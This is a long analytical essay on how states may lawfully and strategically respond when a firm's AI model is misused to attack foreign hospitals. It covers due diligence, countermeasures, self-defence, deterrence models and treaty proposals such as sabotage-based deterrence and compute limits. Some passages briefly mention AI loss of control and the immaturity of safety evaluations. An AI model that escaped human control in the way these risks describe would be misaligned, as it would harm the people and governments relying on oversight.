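In the hospital example, A probably didn't direct the firm or the criminals, so the claim against it has to be that it failed to prevent the harm. The duty to prevent such harm, known as due diligence, goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949. After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them. Under this duty, a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

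The Court didn't infer Albania's knowledge merely from its control of its waters, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because a state can't easily collect proof on another state's territory. B and C would need the same allowance, because records of what the firm told A's government before the release would be in A.

Due diligence requires a state to try to prevent harm, but not to succeed. In 2007 the Court found Serbia in breach of the Genocide Convention for failing to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, although it didn't attribute the massacre itself to Serbia. What a state must do depends largely on its capacity to influence events. If A has licensing powers like those the United States used in June 2026, it can hardly claim to be helpless while the firm is still running the model. If the firm has published the model for anyone to copy, A could still warn hospitals,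 share technical information and pursue any criminals on its territory.

The case is harder if the criminals run copied models on computers in a fourth country. The attack then doesn't come from A's territory, so B would have to argue that A's duty includes preventing a dangerous tool from leaving the country. Existing cases don't settle this.

States also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. A UN group of governmental experts listed it in 2015 among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as a legal obligation, while Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a binding rule for cyber operations exists. In its first statement on health care, in 2020, a group called the Oxford Process said that a state must take all feasible measures against operations from its territory that it knows, or should know, will harm medical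 facilities abroad. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, each of the group's statements on cyber operations has drawn signatures from more than 100 leading figures in international law. The signatories can't make law, but their view gives C a respectable argument.

### Bans and unfriendly acts

B doesn't need to prove any of this to ban the product. The main limits on a ban come from trade agreements, which generally forbid members to discriminate against foreign suppliers but make exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health. B could defend a ban on models that fail a security test, but would have more trouble defending a ban on A's model if a domestic model with the same flaw stayed on sale.

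Several states can use this power together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before deployment. C's market is too small to influence the firm, but C could gain some leverage by joining such a group.

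Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Typical examples are expelling diplomats and ending voluntary aid. Such an act is lawful as long as it breaches no obligation to the other state, whatever the motive. B can therefore lawfully use retorsion on behalf of its own hospitals and do nothing for C's.

B's restriction on exporting parts might not qualify as retorsion. If A and B both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), its rules generally prohibit export restrictions, so B would need an exception. The obvious one is for essential security interests, but a WTO panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that members can't invoke it entirely at their own discretion. If no exception applies, B has to justify the restriction as a countermeasure.

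### Countermeasures

A countermeasure would normally be unlawful, so B may take one only if A has breached an obligation to B. The International Law Commission (2001) set further conditions. B must aim to make A comply, not to punish it. B must first call on A to meet its obligations, then give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must end once A complies.

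B judges for itself whether A is in breach, but if a court later finds that A took all reasonable care, B's measure was unlawful. The risk of such a mistake is serious with AI because investigators may need months to trace an attack, and B may want to act the same day. Countermeasures are available only against states, so B can't use one against the firm. If the firm behaved recklessly but A did everything it reasonably could, A has committed no wrongful act and B has no grounds for a countermeasure.

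Suppose A does nothing after B complains, and B disables the servers running the model. Governments disagree about whether B would need a legal excuse. France says unauthorised intrusion into its systems may violate its sovereignty. The British Attorney General said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. He also said that states need not always give notice before responding, since a warning could defeat a covert operation. If the servers also ran other services, disabling them might well be disproportionate. If they were in a fourth country, A's breach would not excuse B for violating that country's rights.

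A state can instead plead necessity, which doesn't depend on anyone else's breach. B would have to show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it didn't seriously impair an essential interest of another state. Germany and the Netherlands accept that this plea can cover cyber operations. Necessity fits an accident with an AI system better than countermeasures do, because an accident may not involve a breach by any state. But B can't plead necessity if it has another way to protect its hospitals, such as taking them offline, even if that is more expensive.

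### The Security Council and self-defence

The Security Council can act without finding that anyone broke the law. It only has to decide that a situation threatens the peace, which could include a private company's AI deployment. Its binding decisions override states' obligations under other treaties, so sanctions that would otherwise breach a trade agreement become lawful. The Council can also impose general rules. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could in principle do the same for dangerous AI if no permanent member vetoed it.

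If the Security Council has not authorised force, self-defence is the only widely accepted ground for using it on another state's territory without that state's consent. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of a conventional one. Freezing hospital payrolls alone would almost certainly not qualify, though an operation that killed dozens of patients might.

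The identity of the attacker matters too. In 2004 the Court described self-defence in terms of an attack by one state on another. The United States and several other countries claim a right to use force against private groups in states that are unwilling or unable to stop them. If B relied on this doctrine, it would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. It could hardly do so if A were able and willing to shut the servers down by administrative order.

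Lawyers disagree about how early the right of self-defence begins. On the strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, an attack must already be under way. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite the position the United States took after British forces destroyed the steamer Caroline in 1837, which was that the need to act must be instant and overwhelming and leave no choice of means. In 2002 the United States argued that governments should adapt the idea of imminence to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Under a British account from 2017, imminence also depends on the probable scale of the attack and whether the state may have a later chance to stop it.

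The choice between these readings would matter greatly for AI. If A's army had placed malware in B's hospitals and was about to activate it, B could probably act on any reading except the strictest. If A were merely training a model that might one day help someone attack hospitals, B could not satisfy the Caroline test. Accepting the last-chance argument here, on the grounds that nobody can recall a model after its release, would permit preventive war against ordinary research, because almost any government could say the same about a rival's most advanced model. Strikes on weapons sites have raised this dispute, and threats to sabotage AI projects would too.

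### Acting for another injured state

The rule for using force to help C is fairly clear. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that collective self-defence is lawful if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. The rule for milder measures is much less clear.

The 2001 articles distinguish an injured state from other states with a legal interest in a breach. Some obligations, such as the prohibition of genocide, are owed to the international community (erga omnes), so any state may demand that the violator stop. Article 54 preserves a non-injured state's right to take "lawful measures" but doesn't define them, which leaves open whether they include countermeasures. The commission's commentary described state practice on such countermeasures as limited and embryonic. It involved a small number of mostly Western states. For example, European governments banned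 Yugoslav flights in 1998 in response to the Kosovo crisis, even though some of them had aviation agreements with Yugoslavia.

Governments have since taken positions on this question, particularly about cyber operations:

| State | Position on countermeasures for another state |
|---|---|
| Estonia (2019) | States not directly injured may take them to support the victim |
| France (2019) | International law doesn't authorise them |
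| New Zealand (2020) | Open to them in limited circumstances, at the victim's request |
| Canada (2022) | Practice doesn't yet support them, but states may assist a victim that asks |
| Poland (2022) | Permissible in the general interest, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms |

Peremptory norms are rules from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of aggression. Small countries have reason to want Estonia's rule, because a right to take countermeasures is worth little to a state that lacks the means to take them. The main objection is that powerful states could appoint themselves enforcers and choose their targets. Requiring the victim to request help, as New Zealand does, would prevent some of this abuse. But it would not entitle C to anyone's help. These few statements are also too divided to establish a right under customary law.

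Even if the Estonian view prevailed, A's breach might not justify a response by a third state. A ordinarily owes its duty to prevent harm from its territory to the states that suffer the harm, so a third state would have to identify a wider obligation that A had also broken. That would be easier if A's own forces had attacked the hospitals than if A had regulated a company badly.

### Kosovo

NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 is the standard example of an act that many people consider unlawful but legitimate. The Security Council hadn't authorised it, and no NATO member was defending itself or another state against an armed attack. An independent commission of experts concluded in 2000 that the war was illegal, but that it was legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war ended the oppression of Kosovo's Albanian majority.

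Cassese (1999), an Italian judge at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, agreed in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* that the war breached the Charter but was ethically justified. He was replying to the German lawyer Bruno Simma, who thought that only a "thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality and that it should remain an exception. Cassese thought the breach was serious and doubted that calling it exceptional would restrain anyone, since powerful states would have learned that they could ignore the Charter and face nothing worse than public criticism.

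He therefore proposed conditions under which the law might come to permit such wars:

1. Crimes against humanity are killing hundreds or thousands of people, and the government is responsible for them or has collapsed.
2. The authorities refuse to cooperate with international bodies or to admit outside help.
3. Disagreement or a veto prevents the Security Council from taking coercive action.
4. Peaceful means have failed, as far as the urgency allows anyone to try them.
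5. A group of states acts, rather than one dominant power with a client or ally, and most UN members support the action or at least don't oppose it.
6. The group uses proportionate force only to stop the atrocities, and then ends it.

Cassese believed Kosovo came close enough to this pattern to help create a new rule. All 19 NATO members had agreed to act, and the Security Council had voted 12 to 3 against a draft resolution condemning the war. He admitted that states could abuse his conditions and warned that a permanent member that felt threatened might start a much larger war.

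Cassese's evidence for a new rule is fairly weak. Five of the 12 votes against the draft came from NATO members, and a state can decline to condemn a war without accepting a right to wage it. Customary law also requires states to believe that the law permits what they do, yet Cassese observed that the NATO members had offered no legal justification based on the Charter. Later events mostly weakened his case. In 2000 the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention, and the 2005 summit left decisions on the use of force with the Security Council. The United Kingdom still claims such a right, but few other states do.

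Cassese's conditions would also permit selective response, because they allow a group of states to act without ever requiring it to. NATO could have met all six in Kosovo and ignored an equally bad case elsewhere. The conditions would seldom cover a dangerous AI deployment. In the hospital example, A's government isn't massacring anyone and hasn't collapsed, and the victims are abroad. A closer precedent is Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters after its ships hit the mines in the Corfu Channel. Britain acted without permission, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, but it treated Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances and ordered no remedy beyond declaring the violation. B might receive similar leniency if it broke into A's servers to trace an attack, though it could not count on this.

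### Proposals for new rules on AI

Existing law makes A answerable only if someone can show what it knew and what it could have done. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of technology companies require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such warnings could also matter under existing law, because a government whose leading developers say publicly that their products are dangerous will find it harder to claim that it could not have known about the danger.

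In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue from state interests that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they contend that constraints can apply to the process of developing and deploying frontier models, in forms that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

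A treaty that made such constraints binding would change what B and C have to prove. A would be in breach as soon as it let a firm skip a required audit, even if no hospital had yet been harmed and nobody could show what A's ministers knew. C would have no rights under a treaty between the United States and China alone unless the parties chose to give it some. If the treaty were open to all states and its obligations were owed to every party, C could join and demand compliance, as could other parties that the attacks never reached.

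### What B may do, and what others may do for C

B may ban the product at once, subject to its trade agreements, and may take any unfriendly step that breaches no obligation. It should also formally notify A of the attacks. Once A knows about them, its duty to take reasonable steps is much harder to deny. Lee describes an AI hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 for accidents and emergencies, and a message through such a channel could serve as notice.

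If A then fails to do what it reasonably can, B may suspend obligations to A, perhaps including some trade obligations, in proportion to its injury. A brief operation that disabled only the attacking servers might also be lawful. A strike on the data centre would almost certainly be unlawful unless the attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks, were still going on or about to resume, and A would not or could not stop them by other means.

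These rules also require B to lift any measure that depended on its own injury once A protects B's hospitals and compensates B, even if patients in C are still dying. The law thus reinforces the pattern of response that patients in C complained about. To keep up the pressure on their behalf, B would have to rely on unfriendly acts or on the disputed right to take countermeasures for others.

C has the same legal rights as B. It may claim compensation from A, demand that A act, and take its own countermeasures, but it lacks the equipment and trade leverage to do much. A third state may repair C's computers with C's consent, and may ban the product or impose any sanctions that breach no obligation to A. It may use force on C's behalf only if C has suffered an armed attack and asks for help.

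The third state could also help C take its own countermeasures. In Canada's view, a state may lend expertise to a victim that asks for it, while the victim alone decides how to respond. This would suit C, which mainly lacks expertise. But if the third state's own operators broke into A's servers, A could argue that the third state had violated A's rights without having suffered an injury that would excuse the violation.

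No general rule requires the third state to do any of this. The closest is Article 41 of the commission's text, which requires states to cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, but the commission was unsure whether existing law imposed that duty. A's failure to supervise a software firm would probably not be a breach of that kind.

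## Strategic models and proposals for responding to dangerous AI

The law obliges third states to do almost nothing for C, so C's safety depends on which responses those states find worthwhile and on what attackers expect them to do. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much those expectations matter.

### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a deployer gains G from a dangerous deployment. Other states respond with probability p, and a response makes the deployer lose L. The expected loss is pL, so the threat of a response deters the deployer when pL is greater than G. If G is 10 and L is 40, p has to be above 0.25.

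| Arrangement | p for harm to B | p for harm to C | Expected penalty (B, C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective response | 0.9 | 0.05 | 36, 2 | B is safe and the harm shifts to C |
| Universal rule, poorly enforced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8, 8 | Neither is safe |
| Universal rule, better enforced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12, 12 | Both are safe |

Under selective response, the deployer attacks C instead of B because it still expects a net gain of 8 there. The average probability of a response across the two countries is 0.475, well above the 0.3 that would protect both under a universal rule. Much of B's effort is unnecessary, because any probability of a response above 0.25 deters attacks on it.

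States may not be able to fix this by moving effort from B to C. B responds almost every time because its own hospitals are at stake, and it can't transfer that motive to anyone else. B might also prefer the selective arrangement, because under the universal rule with p at 0.3, deterrence fails for both countries once the deployer's gain reaches 12, whereas B's own threat works until the gain reaches 36.

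A larger penalty can make up for a low probability that it will be imposed. With p at 0.2, any penalty above 50 would protect both countries. But countermeasures have to be proportionate, and governments may hesitate to impose a very large penalty on an important trading partner, which would lower p.

The model also assumes that the deployer knows harm will follow, but a careless developer doesn't know this. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer 10, and that one untested release in ten seriously harms B. Even if B responds to such harm nine times in ten with a penalty of 40, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6, which is less than the developer saves. B's threat would then deter deployers who know they will cause harm, but not careless ones. A penalty for skipping the test avoids this problem because it applies whether or not harm follows. Many AI proposals have this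 advantage because they regulate training or testing rather than harm.

States will also sometimes punish the wrong party. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a developer that can join a safety regime honestly, join and cheat, or stay out. In this model, the deterrent to cheating is the penalty multiplied by the difference between a cheat's chance of being punished and an honest developer's. In the example above, if innocent deployers had a 0.1 chance of being punished, the universal rule with p at 0.3 would no longer deter a gain of 10, because (0.3 − 0.1) × 40 is only 8. Errors on this scale are quite possible with AI agents, and they would also make honest developers less willing to join.

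### Who joins, and how much they promise

Someone must spend money and lose goodwill to raise p for C, and every state would rather someone else did. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem by asking which treaties would hold together if no authority could force states to join or comply.

Suppose a simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, has ten identical states. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 10 but adds 4 to the payoff of each of the ten, including itself.

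- A state acting alone would pay 10 for a benefit of 4, so it doesn't act.
- Three members each get 12 and pay 10. If one left, the other two would get only 8 each and would give up as well, so leaving would cost the first state its gain of 2.
- A fourth state would gain 6 by joining, but it gets 12 for nothing by staying out.

The treaty stops growing at three members, though every state would gain 30 if all ten joined. If each state's restraint were worth 6 to every state instead of 4, two members would be enough for both to benefit from restraint, and the treaty would stop at two. Barrett concluded more generally that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract many members only when they add little to what states would have done anyway.

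In later work he compared demanding treaties among a few states with modest treaties that include every state. A modest promise is easier to sustain among many states because each gains little by breaking it. The others can then deter violations with a mild punishment that does little harm to themselves. For AI, a duty to report serious incidents might attract nearly every state, while a ban on training the largest models might hold only among a few. Restricting trade with non-members, as the ozone treaty did, can ease this trade-off by making it less attractive to stay out.

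In AI, unlike in Barrett's model with ten identical states, a few countries matter far more than the rest. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, three American laboratories account for most frontier training runs, and the comparable Chinese list has six firms. A treaty on frontier training could therefore achieve something with very few members, at least for now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that states outside an agreement would have to be cautious, too far behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. A treaty against the misuse of copied models needs far more members, since criminals can run them almost anywhere.

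The danger also may not shrink in proportion to the number of states that hold back. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by nine states out of ten might do almost nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose each state gets a benefit of 40, but only if all ten comply. A state that complies then gains a net 30 if all the others do too, and loses 10 if even one doesn't. No state wants to free-ride, because that would ruin the result for itself too, but each needs to be confident that all the others will comply.

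Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss a version of this choice for two rivals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. On the view they criticise, a country that races alone gets a payoff of 4 and its rival gets 0, while each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They reply that this ignores how racing would harm even the winner, including by raising the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. If those harms brought the lone racer's payoff below 3, neither country would gain by starting to race when the other was not racing.

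A country that was certain its rival would race might still want to race, since racing would give it a payoff of 2 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted in that case, but find such certainty implausible and argue that a country can influence its rival's choice. Their argument is strongest if governments share their view of the risks, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still expect a payoff of 4 from racing.

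*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model of races in which states trade safety against performance and a disaster would affect them all. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A widespread belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest could therefore lead states to take more risks.

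### Restricting the technology to a club

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, offer a taxonomy rather than equations. They sort arrangements by who enforces them and by whether they apply to a technology's development, its spread or its deployment. For governing states' military use of AI, they consider four options potentially viable:

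- a club of states that keeps the technology to itself and agrees on norms for using it, which they call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,
- verifiable limits on what every state may develop,
- a single international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI,
- domination by whichever actor gets too far ahead for anyone to catch.

In an NPT+ regime, the members decide who may have the technology, and they can rely largely on tracking goods that cross borders. Non-members forgo the technology and receive some of its benefits as compensation, for example by using AI systems through an interface that the members control. Most of the demands fall on non-members, which makes the regime easier for powerful states to accept. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technology. They found no clear case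 in which major powers restricted the development of such a technology without a ready substitute.

NPT+ would probably bring back selective enforcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that major powers have an incentive to ignore violations by friendly states. If A were a close ally of the club's leading member, the arrangement would not make a response to the attacks on C's hospitals much more likely.

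Limits that bind the major powers would have to satisfy their security planners, who would ask how long it takes to discover a violation, how soon the violator could gain a decisive advantage, whether others could stop it in time, and how their own state would fare if the regime collapsed. Cooperation between states often relies on the threat of later retaliation, but with very powerful AI, one successful violation might leave the violator too strong for anyone to retaliate. This is a problem for any treaty whose members enforce it by punishing one another, including the ones Barrett studied. An international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but a state might capture the body that ran it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a club, verifiable limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

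### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much more selective arrangement, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, through measures ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this partly describes the current situation, because large AI projects are already vulnerable to such attacks.

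Each rival decides for itself when to act, based on whatever its intelligence services can find. A state that can't sabotage anyone has no real say, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the major powers to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. The arrangement doesn't help C in the hospital example. Criminals who close its wards don't threaten any great power's position, so no rival has a reason to sabotage the firm.

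Sabotage also has to succeed often to deter projects with a large payoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project costs 20 and success is worth 100. If rivals stopped half of all such projects, each would still have an expected payoff of 50, well above its cost. Rivals would have to stop more than 80% of them to bring the expected payoff below the cost.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise another objection in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often badly wrong. Two governments could disagree about whether the same project threatened them. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

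*Superintelligence Strategy* offers some answers to these worries, recommending that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to reduce misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states would struggle to hide projects of the necessary size. This is a good reply as long as frontier training needs enormous data centres. But a rival can't learn from seeing a data centre what the model inside can do, or how close it is to a capability that would justify an attack.

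Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, but they think carefully crafted deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing. Threatening limited cyber sabotage, combined with inspections, seems much easier to justify than threatening to bomb data centres.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI. Its members would protect their supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's rivals would eventually accept this offer rather than compete.

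The coalition's governments would decide whom to restrict, based mostly on what kind of government a country has and which side it takes. A state could therefore lose access to chips without having deployed anything dangerous. Countries outside the coalition would share in its benefits if they supported it, but adversaries would not. The plan is less clear about what would happen if a member's own firm caused the harm. If A belonged to the coalition, other members might be reluctant to punish it on behalf of C.

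A more recent proposal would do more for C. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Amodei called in June 2026 for independent testing of frontier models above a set threshold of computing power. Governments could block or reverse a deployment if assessors judged it to pose an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. If A had such a law, its regulator could keep a model off the market because it made attacks on hospitals too easy. C's patients would benefit even if nobody in A had thought about them. Reversing a release would help them less if criminals already had copies of the model.

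The main objection to the coalition is that trying to win a race makes the race more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can guarantee an American victory, and that even a winner might lose control of the AI it built. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States has something to lose by provoking it.

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Building it more carefully would reduce the danger, but the leading American firms also compete with one another, and a lead over China doesn't by itself give any of them a reason to slow down. The argument therefore depends on domestic rules like the ones Amodei proposed in June 2026.

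### An agreement led by the United States and China

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts with the two main rivals instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that developers don't know how to make such a system safe and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

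The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the upper limit. The treaty also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

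Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start. Unless that research stopped, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

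An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join later. Scher and colleagues keep it small so that the members can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but each side could also gather evidence of its own. The evidence would come from:

- chip supply chains and power consumption,
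- inspections of data centres,
- intelligence agencies,
- interviews with researchers,
- whistleblowers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if states let them into data centres, but that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. They also worried about training spread across many smaller sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the comparison with uranium is limited because chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect.

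States that stayed outside the coalition would face increasing pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries agreed to pause, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer outsiders security and access to computing for permitted uses, while restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to them. It could then impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could disrupt the project by other means. A summary of Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* mentions destroying infrastructure as one possibility.

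This solves Barrett's problem by making it disadvantageous to stay out, but it raises a problem of legitimacy, because states with no seat on the Council would have to obey rules they can't change. The treaty itself also couldn't authorise force against a state that never signed it. Capable and motivated actors would still have to carry out the harshest measures, because the draft leaves countries to use whatever means they have. It is also hard to see who except China would enforce the agreement against the United States, or who except the United States would enforce it against China.

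Scher and colleagues answer several objections, including that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that without the agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This reply holds only if superintelligence is as close and as powerful as they believe. A reader who doubts this will think the agreement creates new surveillance powers to protect against a remote danger.

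Another objection is that governments could pause later. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. They concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to it through transparency measures.

The focus on training leaves the hospital case largely unaddressed. If the firm had trained its model before the treaty, or within the limit, the release would not break any rule, and criminals could keep using copies. The treaty holds every country's training runs to the same standard, but it covers only a small part of what counts as a dangerous deployment.

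On the online forum LessWrong, eva b describes a plan for middle powers to start such an agreement without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict trade with any country, including the United States and China, that refused to join a verification scheme like the one in Scher's draft. This would give states such as B a larger role. But trade restrictions also hurt the states that impose them, and each middle power would have a reason to let others go first.

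### Pausing only when tests show a danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and then sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let frontier development continue unless assessors found an unacceptable risk. A developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test AI, would oversee the audits as an international network with authority to pause development.

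The trigger thus has two parts. Projects that use more than a set amount of computing face an audit, and experts then judge whether the risk is acceptable. Neither part has a settled standard. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found in other proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Tests of dangerous capabilities are immature. Rewording a question can significantly change a model's results, and the United Kingdom's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

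Many cases may therefore depend on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model able to answer biology questions can't necessarily help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a pause is justified. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti's approach could leave a dangerous model in use while investigators gathered proof, whereas under Miotti and Wasil's, regulators would hold up many harmless models. Miotti and Wasil's rule seems better for models that anyone will be able to copy, because a later pause can't recall them.

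*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that member states are ultimately responsible for enforcement, including pauses, so responses could become selective again. The institutes might agree that a model made in A was dangerous, but A's government could delay the order if it valued the firm highly. C would at least have an independent finding to cite, which it lacks today.

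A state outside the treaty would have no duty to submit to audits. Members would monitor hardware through customs records, financial data and reports of sales, so an outsider might find it hard to buy many chips unnoticed. The outside state could still host criminals who use an existing model.

### Deciding when limits should end

States may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't see how it would end. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) considers how one might end. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training like the one in Scher's draft, while a few less capable states remain outside. He also assumes that the signatories can't switch off one another's chips, so their main reason to comply is to protect their reputations.

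Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with withdrawal by a single state. For AI, a fixed expiry date would be easy to verify but wouldn't show whether the danger had passed, and developers could prepare for a rush on the day the limit ended. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its view. He recommends a fixed period followed by conditions for safe development, which a new organisation would specify. Governments would keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

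He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a non-signatory obtained enough chips to match the leading signatories and started building a data centre to house them, signatories that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs before the non-signatory was ready.

This makes joining less risky, because no member has to stay in the agreement while an outsider overtakes it, but it also weakens the commitment. The United States or China could withdraw on four months' notice, which would give the remaining members very little time to agree on a response. A state outside the agreement could give every member grounds to withdraw by acquiring enough chips. The members would therefore have a strong reason to keep chips away from outsiders, including countries that wanted them for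 hospitals.

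## Studies of which crises draw a response and whether responses work

The deterrence model assumed that other states respond to 90% of attacks on B and 5% of attacks on C. Nobody has measured such rates for dangerous AI deployments, but researchers have counted how often the Security Council acts on humanitarian crises and looked for what distinguishes the crises it acts on.

### Thirty-one crises, 1991–2004

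Martin Binder's *Paths to intervention* (2015) compares the Council's responses to 31 violent crises. Binder used Kosovo as the minimum for inclusion because many people saw it as a fairly limited crisis that still drew a strong response. Every crisis included had at least two consecutive years of armed conflict, along with displacement, hunger or disease. Much of the earlier research had looked mainly at crises where somebody intervened, so it couldn't show how they differed from the neglected ones.

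Binder scored the strongest action the Council took in each crisis: 0 for nothing, 0.16 for humanitarian aid, 0.32 for observers, 0.48 for traditional peacekeepers, 0.64 for economic sanctions, 0.8 for peacekeepers with a mandate to use some force, and 1 for military intervention. Scores above 0.5 mean coercive action. The Council took coercive action in 13 of the 31 crises and did nothing in only two, Kashmir and Turkey.

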